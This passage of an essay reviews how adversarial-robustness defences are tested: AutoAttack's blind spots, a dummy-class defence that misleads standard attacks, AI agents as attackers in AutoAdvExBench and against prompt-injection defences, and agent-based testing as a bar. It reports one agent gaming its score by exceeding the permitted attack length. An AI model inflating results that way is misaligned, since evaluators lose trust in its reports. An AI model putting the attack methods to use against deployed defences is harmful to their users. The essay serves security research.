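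AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a defence that satisfies the rules. On k-Winners-Take-All, random search lowered accuracy more than 10 points below what the three gradient-based attacks had achieved together, a warning sign that gradient-based attacks may be failing. When Croce and colleagues restarted the random search 30 times, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% with an attack designed for this defence. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever random search improves on the other attacks by more than 0.2 points.

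Progress was slow even with a trusted ranking. In March 2021 the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench kept 66.6% accuracy under attack, and the best today keeps about 75%. Both used adversarial training. The ranking made it much easier to see which ideas worked, but few new ideas worked, as we would expect if robustness itself is hard to achieve.

### How an extra class absorbs the attack

Once a test is standard, designers keep the changes that raise their score. Some of those changes may only make the test less effective, even if nobody intends this. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found an example in a defence that Yanyun Wang and others proposed in 2024 to reduce the accuracy lost in adversarial training.

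An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has ten outputs, one for each class. The defended network has twenty, because every real class gets a "dummy" partner. Training teaches the network to label an unaltered image of a cat "cat" and an attacked one "dummy cat". In use, the network converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so either output counts as correct.

The attacks in AutoAttack try to make some other output exceed the correct one. With $K$ real classes, and the dummy partner of class $y$ numbered $y+K$, they look for an image where

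$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

The easiest way to achieve this is usually to raise the dummy partner, because the network has learned to send attacked images there. But the network is wrong only if a different class beats both outputs:

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose an attack leaves "cat" with a logit of 1, "dummy cat" with 5 and "dog" with 2. The first expression is $1 - 5 = -4$, which meets the attack's objective. The second is $5 - 2 = 3$, so the network still classifies the image as a cat. The attack has used its permitted change to move the image from "cat" to "dummy cat", and both count as correct.

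Yu and colleagues changed the attack's goal to lowering both outputs at once, with more weight on whichever is higher. They tested it on networks that combined dummy classes with three existing kinds of adversarial training, using a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Data and training method | No attack | AutoAttack | Attack with the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 88.8% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
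| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.7% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 89.5% | 57.2% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 70.7% | 25.2% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.7% | 27.4% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency | 72.3% | 25.7% | 14.2% |

The new attack did better against the first network in three steps than AutoAttack had in 4,900. The 29.5% accuracy is also well below the 44.0% that the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues kept under AutoAttack. The comparison is rough because the two networks have different designs, but it suggests that the dummy classes raised ordinary accuracy partly by reducing robustness, and that AutoAttack did not detect the reduction.

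As described, a dummy-class network follows all three of RobustBench's rules, since it has useful gradients and involves no randomness or optimisation problem. The automatic warning is also unlikely to help, because it compares AutoAttack's components with one another, and they all have the same wrong objective. A better selection of attacks might not solve the problem either. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that combines attacks automatically, but it builds on those already in AutoAttack. Somebody had to read how the defence worked and notice that the test was measuring the wrong thing. After that, only a small change was needed, much as with most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

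Another complaint about fixed tests is that they leave out some kinds of attack. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, lists the reliability of fixed suites as one of the field's open disagreements. The paper cites an experiment with 16 models and nine kinds of attack, in which accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing. This is a good reason not to treat a RobustBench score as a measure of safety in use, and the leaderboard's founders say the same. The experiment doesn't make the score wrong, because the score covers only small pixel changes.

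### AI agents as testers

An AI agent might avoid the problem with fixed tests, because it can read the defence before attacking it. AutoAdvExBench, the collection of runnable defences that Carlini and colleagues assembled, measures how well agents do this. The agent receives the defence's code, a working example of how to run it, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them. It may also receive the defence's paper, though in early trials the paper did not help and sometimes worsened the results. The agent has to return an altered version of each image, and a defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

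The first of two sets of defences contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers, using the code researchers released. The second contains 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which rewrote published ideas to make them simple to analyse.

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on the research code used the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It broke 21% of the research defences and 54% of the simplified ones. Carlini and colleagues had divided the work into four stages, which shows where it failed:

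| Stage | Research defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image in a usable form | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before any attack had begun. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have.

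In the final version, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the research code. The rise from 21% to 37% overstates how much the models had improved, because the first figure is for one agent and the second is for several. The best single-model result they report in that version is 30% of the research code, by Claude Opus 4, which also broke 79% of the simplified defences.

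These figures are for models from mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published AutoAdvExBench scores for 2026 models, and the public logs of attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main difficulty in the first version was working with unfamiliar code, and agents have become much better at that since mid-2025, so a current agent would probably score considerably higher.

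The highest possible score is probably below 100%, because some defences work. The network by Mądry and colleagues is 87.1% accurate without an attack and 44.0% accurate under AutoAttack, so it keeps just over half of its original accuracy. By this measure, it would survive an attack as strong as AutoAttack. Carlini and colleagues deliberately included only a few variants of adversarial training, so this affects a small part of the collection.

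*AutoDojo* (2026) extended automatic adaptive testing to language models, testing ten defences against prompt injection on agents. Five of them had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the automatic attack got through four of those five. The exception was Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls and had also withstood the handwritten attack by Narisetty and colleagues. Its resistance to the automatic attack is stronger evidence of robustness than its resistance to the handwritten one, and fits the view that rules outside the model are easier to defend than the model's judgement.

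### Surviving an agent as the minimum bar

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since improved on the published attack algorithms for language models, and proposes that any new defence should at least survive attacks by such agents. This directly addresses the designer's conflict of interest, because an agent has no stake in the result. It is also cheap, since an attempt on one defence in the first AutoAdvExBench study cost about $0.50 to $4, depending on the model.

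As with any other attack, an agent's failure to break a defence does not prove that the defence is secure. All 16 defences written in old TensorFlow code survived every agent, for reasons unrelated to security. If journals and conferences adopted the bar without further checks, confusing code would help a paper get accepted. A reviewer could guard against this by first asking the agent to attack the defence with no limit on how much it can change the input. That attack must succeed if the agent can run the code and search properly.

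Whether a defence passes also depends on which agent tests it. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon withstood weaker attackers but not stronger ones. Designers who repeatedly test against the same agent, and keep whatever defeats it, could end up with a defence that exploits patterns in how that agent attacks. This would be harder than exploiting AutoAttack, because an agent can change its goal after reading the code, but designers would have the same incentive to do it.

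Reporting how much effort an attack took may therefore be more useful than reporting whether it succeeded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks the safeguards of four language models by the estimated cost of reliably defeating them, which was under $300 for two models and at least $14,000 for the other two.

Successful attacks are much easier to trust than failed ones, at least for images, because a program can check that each image stays within the limit and that the network misclassifies it. The check is necessary because an agent can raise its score without improving the attack. In one of the *Claudini* experiments, an agent that had run out of real improvements did this by exceeding the permitted attack length and trying many random starting points. This is easier to do with jailbreaks, because nobody can define success exactly.

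Agents may also be relying on attacks they have already seen. Some defences in AutoAdvExBench had been broken in published work that the models could have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues thought in 2025 that this mattered little, because giving an agent the paper that described the attack did not significantly improve its results. But in 2026, *Claudini* reported that agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning existing methods, and did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. They might therefore fail to break a defence when doing so takes a new idea. However, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences using only known tools, so an agent that applied those tools well would have caught most of the failures of the past decade. It would be harder for an agent to work out, as Yu and colleagues did, that the standard goal is the wrong one.

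A tool that finds weaknesses for designers can also find them for attackers. *Claudini* plays down this risk, arguing that its attacks need access to a model's parameters and that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them. But the need for access does little to protect models whose parameters are public. Cheap agents also weaken the argument that real attackers don't bother with sophisticated methods, because that argument rests partly on the skill and time those methods used to require. Designers have the advantage that they can test and repair a defence before releasing it. After release, attackers can try each newer agent against it, so designers would have to keep repeating the test for as long as anyone relies on the defence.
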